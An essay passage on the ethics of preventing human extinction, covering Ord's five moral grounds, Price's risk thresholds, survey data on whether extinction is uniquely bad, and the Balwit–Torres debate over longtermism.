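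### What states do when nobody speaks for everyone

So far, states have usually put national security ahead of appeals to humanity, although critics of existential security mostly worry that such appeals will work too well. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries went on building bombs. Their arsenals peaked at some 70,000 nuclear warheads. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of all or most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars and reduced the danger.

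Buzan and Wæver use "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to securitise something on a scale larger than a single state, sometimes for all of humanity. Sears spent his last years studying why great powers fail to deal with existential risks. According to *Two meetings*, a colleague's tribute to him, he presented a complete theory of "macrosecuritisation failure" on the day he died.

Some of the failure can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine states can each start a weapons programme that lowers its owner's risk of disaster by two percentage points but raises every country's risk, including the owner's, by one. Each state lowers its own risk by one point by going ahead, whatever the others do, so its government may have received sound national security advice to do so. If all nine go ahead, each state's risk falls by two points and rises by nine,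 leaving it seven points higher than if nobody had started. The risk to every country outside the group rises by nine points.

The nine states could escape this without mentioning humanity, because a treaty banning the programmes would benefit each of them. They would only need to trust one another or be able to check compliance. But if only one state could build the weapon, it would come out a point ahead by doing so, and nobody would have anything to offer it in exchange for stopping. People in every other country would bear a risk they had not accepted. To object, they would have to say that the state has no right to endanger them, which is already a claim on behalf of people outside its borders. Hobson and Corry are right to doubt that the sense of a common "we" Chakrabarty hopes for could ever be free of particular interests. Yet without some such claim, a small country's objection counts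 for very little.

People can make claims on behalf of humanity without giving anyone exceptional powers. In their 1955 manifesto, Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and so asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons also rested partly on the fear that nobody could predict what they would do once released. It took a power away from states, whereas securitisation usually expands their powers.

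The Biological Weapons Convention was weakly enforced. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which was easier to hide because the treaty provided for no inspectors. Bostrom could fairly point to this as evidence that restraint without some form of global governance is not enough. But inspectors would only need access to certain laboratories in every country, which wouldn't require watching eight billion people.

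## Can the case for preventing extinction do without a theory of humanity?

Defenders of existential risk research can reply that preventing extinction doesn't require a theory of humanity. An inspector who searches a laboratory for a banned virus, for example, doesn't need to know what humanity is. Defenders can grant nearly everything the critics say about the field's style, its founders and what its researchers read, and still insist that a disaster that killed everyone would be terrible and that somebody should try to prevent it.

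This minimal case needs very little moral theory. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Catholic would all object to eight billion deaths, though for different reasons. Even David Benatar, a philosopher who argues that being born is always a harm, opposes killing people who already exist.

Survival is also a condition of politics. The citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp propose require living people, and so does any further argument about what humanity is. As with Schmelzle's "meta-value", this makes survival important but does not justify every sacrifice made for it.

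Defenders can add that a practical field may leave theory to others, and that an idea's origins do not refute it, since a calculation can be correct even if a billionaire paid for it. But origins matter when readers have to take a number on trust. Ord puts the existential risk from artificial intelligence this century at 1 in 10. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books guesses that he multiplied a 50 per cent chance that machines will surpass human intelligence by a one-in-five chance that the result will be catastrophic. Nobody can check the one in five against past cases, so it is fair to ask who made the estimate and whom they had been talking to.

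### Counting only the living

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes a version of the minimal case that rests mainly on people now alive. His rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, but engineers surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

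For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. He treats that as an upper limit on acceptable risk. If eight billion people face a risk of one in ten million, the average number of deaths is

$$\frac{8\,000\,000\,000}{10\,000\,000} = 800$$

This is about as many people as two large airliners carry. Preventing that many deaths is worth some effort, but road accidents kill more than a thousand times as many people every year. At a risk of 1 in 10, the average is 800 million deaths, and hardly anything else would matter as much. The minimal case is therefore very strong when the danger is probable and rather weak when it is remote.

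Bostrom's argument, by contrast, depends on counting future people. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If only people now alive count, the same reduction saves an expected 80 lives.

Price considers the objection that anyone could block any project by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. He replies that people have to rely on experts to judge such claims, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

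### Ord's five grounds

Ord gives several reasons for preventing existential catastrophe, and they depend on very different premises. The EA Forum's entry *Ethics of existential risk* lists five "moral foundations" from his book: the present, the future, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance.

The appeal to the present is the minimal case, and it requires neither longtermism nor any idea of humanity's potential.

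The appeal to the future depends on the claims, or something close to them, that future people count as much as present ones, that it would be a loss if they never existed, and that their lives are likely to go well. This is also the argument that moves Ord most. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he says that a "wonderful and vast future" inspires him to think about the risks.

Ord argues that earlier generations began projects too large for any one generation to finish, such as ending war and understanding the universe, and left languages, poetry and traditions for later people to look after. Anyone who sees themselves as an heir can feel obliged to carry on what they left, without believing in trillions of descendants or wanting to become posthuman. This argument also covers some of the losses that Bostrom's definition leaves out, because destroying a single people ends its language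 and its unfinished projects.

The appeal to civilisational virtues treats humanity as an agent with a character. In an interview about *The Precipice*, Ord calls humanity "crazily impatient and imprudent". He compares looking two elections ahead to a person thinking only about the next eight hours. This criticism relies on the appeal to the future, since such a person is imprudent only if a long life lies ahead. It also assumes that humanity can act as one. Ord partly concedes this difficulty when he says that the problem would not be very hard in a "single player game", but that countries that hold back may see others run ahead.

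The argument from cosmic significance depends on whether we are alone. Ord thinks that if no other beings can understand the universe or respond to moral reasons, "responsibility for the history of the universe is entirely on us". Nobody knows whether we are alone. Even if we are, the argument needs a view of what beings like us could add to the universe, so it relies heavily on humanity's potential.

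The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks Ord's reasons for preventing extinction set no limit on sacrifice. If the risk of extinction stays at one in six per century, the expected future is worth about six centuries like this one. Permanently halving the risk makes it worth twelve, and leaving only natural risks makes it worth 10,000. As humanity becomes safer, its future is worth more, and people seem obliged to give up more for it.

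This runaway result occurs only if people today can reduce the risk in every later century. In Thorstad's model, halving the risk in this century alone adds only half the value of one century, no matter how safe the world already is.

The reviewer's own answer uses Scheffler's idea that our lives would lose much of their meaning if humanity were about to end. On this view, people should do enough to give the things they work for a reasonable hope of success, and leave the rest to their successors. This sets a vague limit on what they should do. A cancer researcher may need humanity to last another fifty years and a composer may hope for three hundred, but their work gives neither much reason to worry about extinction in ten thousand years.

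### How bad do people think extinction is?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned Parfit's comparison into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order. Those who did then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 and 100 per cent. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

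The researchers randomly gave people one of five versions. The first only described the three outcomes. In the second, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in the third, it made people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the fifth, humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

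The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad in Britain and in later rounds that the same team ran with other groups.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
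| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. More people notice the loss of the species when the victims are zebras, or when people are made sterile instead of killed, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might come to agree with Parfit if they thought about it more carefully.

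The reminder is the best test of that suggestion, because it corrects the neglect without a promise that the future will be good. With the reminder, British participants split evenly, and about three in five American participants still disagreed with Parfit. Large majorities agreed with him only when the researchers described a utopia.

Besides describing a better future, the utopian version guaranteed that humanity would recover, whereas the reminder said only that it could. The utopian version also stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some of the extra 27 percentage points may come from these differences.

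Even so, critics have good evidence here that the special badness of extinction depends partly on a picture of the future, though not necessarily a transhumanist one. The text that persuaded most people described people who were much happier than they are today, and mentioned no posthumans, space settlements or conscious machines.

Most people who worked on existential risk or cared most about it found extinction uniquely bad even without the picture. In the plain version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86 per cent) did so. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited it through an effective altruist newsletter and social media groups, where many readers probably already knew Parfit's argument. But the gap between 86 and 23 per cent is better evidence that the field's values are unusual than Cremer and Kemp had.

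In a separate survey, the researchers asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the "better" side of the midpoint. This is at most weak support for the premise that Narveson rejected.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, but did not repeat the three-way comparison. Between 66 and 70 per cent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample said it would be bad. In the 2019 survey, 78 per cent had said so, but that survey did not offer "neither good nor bad" as an answer. More than a fifth of people chose that answer in each of the later surveys.

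How highly people prioritised preventing extinction depended on how they were asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

This ranking does not show that the public supports the minimal case over longtermism, because respondents were probably not applying either theory. The median American in these surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that means 400 million expected deaths, which would be an enormous problem even if future people did not count. Yet the median American also said that the chance would have to reach 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority.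 Teaching people to multiply probabilities by outcomes did not change their priorities.

### Balwit's reply to Torres

In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Balwit (2021) defends longtermism against two essays by Émile Torres. Her most effective complaint is that Torres quotes Bostrom selectively. Torres quotes him as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", but leaves out that he was describing what follows "for standard utilitarians". Torres also quotes his description of a recoverable disaster as "a small misstep for mankind", but not the next sentence, in which he suggests regarding both such a disaster and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

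Balwit denies that humanity's potential is an abstraction, and says it refers to the billions of people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. She asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Many would be sad not to have children, but something else would be lost too, because eventually nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Judging by the sterility experiment, many people, though not most, share this intuition.

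She also says that longtermists agree much more about what to avoid than about what to build, and that few of them care about transhumanism. Humanity might fulfil its potential as a "flourishing earth-based humanity" that lasts a billion years on a fairer and more peaceful planet. In her reading, Bostrom and Ord only want to stop anyone from permanently removing the choice to become something else.

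This is a good answer to the charge that longtermism requires transhumanism, but it doesn't fit Bostrom's definitions. If the people on Balwit's peaceful planet freely chose, generation after generation, to do without some advanced technologies, they would remain free to choose but never reach technological maturity. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, that is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. Balwit has defended a more modest view than Bostrom's. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, is more open about doing this. He accepts that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" and argues that newer versions of the view, above all Ord's, avoid them.

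Balwit is less convincing on whether longtermism could be used to justify harm. She cites longtermists' writing on the dangers of fanaticism, which is relevant, but also their good character, their donations and how many of them are vegetarian. The character of today's longtermists doesn't answer critics who fear a global surveillance system, because those critics are worried about whoever will be running it in fifty years.

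In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replied that Balwit "gets almost everything wrong". Torres also noted that Balwit worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was therefore defending "her boss' views". Readers should know where she worked, but if an idea's origins do not refute it, her employer does not refute her argument either.

### Is extinction a distraction?

Balwit says longtermists are asking where the next donation would do the most good, not where all of society's money should go. She estimates that they were spending roughly $200 million a year, while the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. Critics of the AI debate worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased software, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

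Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its supporters claim that such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future systems. For each claim, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

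They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the rise better. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

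One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. Their evidence shows that politicians kept working on present harms, but it doesn't rule out that politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Price makes a better practical point in reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday: regulators have to deal with both present harms and extinction risk, and what they decide now may limit what anyone can do later.

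### What each step needs

Critics can accept the minimal case and answer that the field goes well beyond it. The table separates the steps.

| Step in the argument | What it needs | Ord's grounds that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent disasters that would kill everyone | Killing people is bad | The present |
| Extinction is far worse than the death of nearly everyone | Survivors would recover, and losing what came after would be a great loss | The future, the past, cosmic significance |
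| A permanent loss of potential can be as bad as extinction | A standard for what humanity should have become | The future, cosmic significance |
| Preventing these outcomes comes before almost everything else | A vast expected future that people today can protect | The future, cosmic significance |
| Certain people may decide what everyone must do about it | A theory of political authority | None |

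Civilisational virtues are missing from the table because they are reasons to take care, not ways of ranking outcomes.

The premises affect what people should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can prevent only one of two pandemics. The first has a 10 per cent chance of killing half the world, after which the survivors would recover. The second has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the government counts only present people, it should prevent the first, because that saves 400 million lives on average, compared with 80 million for the second. If it also counts Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, preventing the second is about 250,000 times more valuable.

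In Thorstad's high-risk example, surviving this century is worth only five centuries, or 50 billion lives at ten billion per century. Preventing the extinction pandemic would then save the equivalent of 500 million lives, not much more than the 400 million saved by preventing the other pandemic. So the overriding priority of preventing extinction depends on the claim that humanity will soon become much safer. Mathers was still asking other effective altruists in 2025 whether anyone had a good answer to Thorstad's lower estimates (*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*).

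People who agree on every moral premise in the table can still disagree about policy. In the interview about *The Precipice*, Ord advises against trying to slow technological progress. He thinks the few people who care about the long-term future would waste their energy by trying, and would "annoy and alienate" those they need to persuade. Balwit says many longtermists would slow technology down if they could. This disagreement is about tactics, but the result affects everyone, including people who would accept slower progress for a lower risk of dying.

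The managers who launched *Challenger* made a terrible decision, but everyone knew that making it was their job. In 2023, Price thought that no institution yet had the equivalent job for artificial intelligence. Nobody can work out who should have that job by counting the lives at stake.
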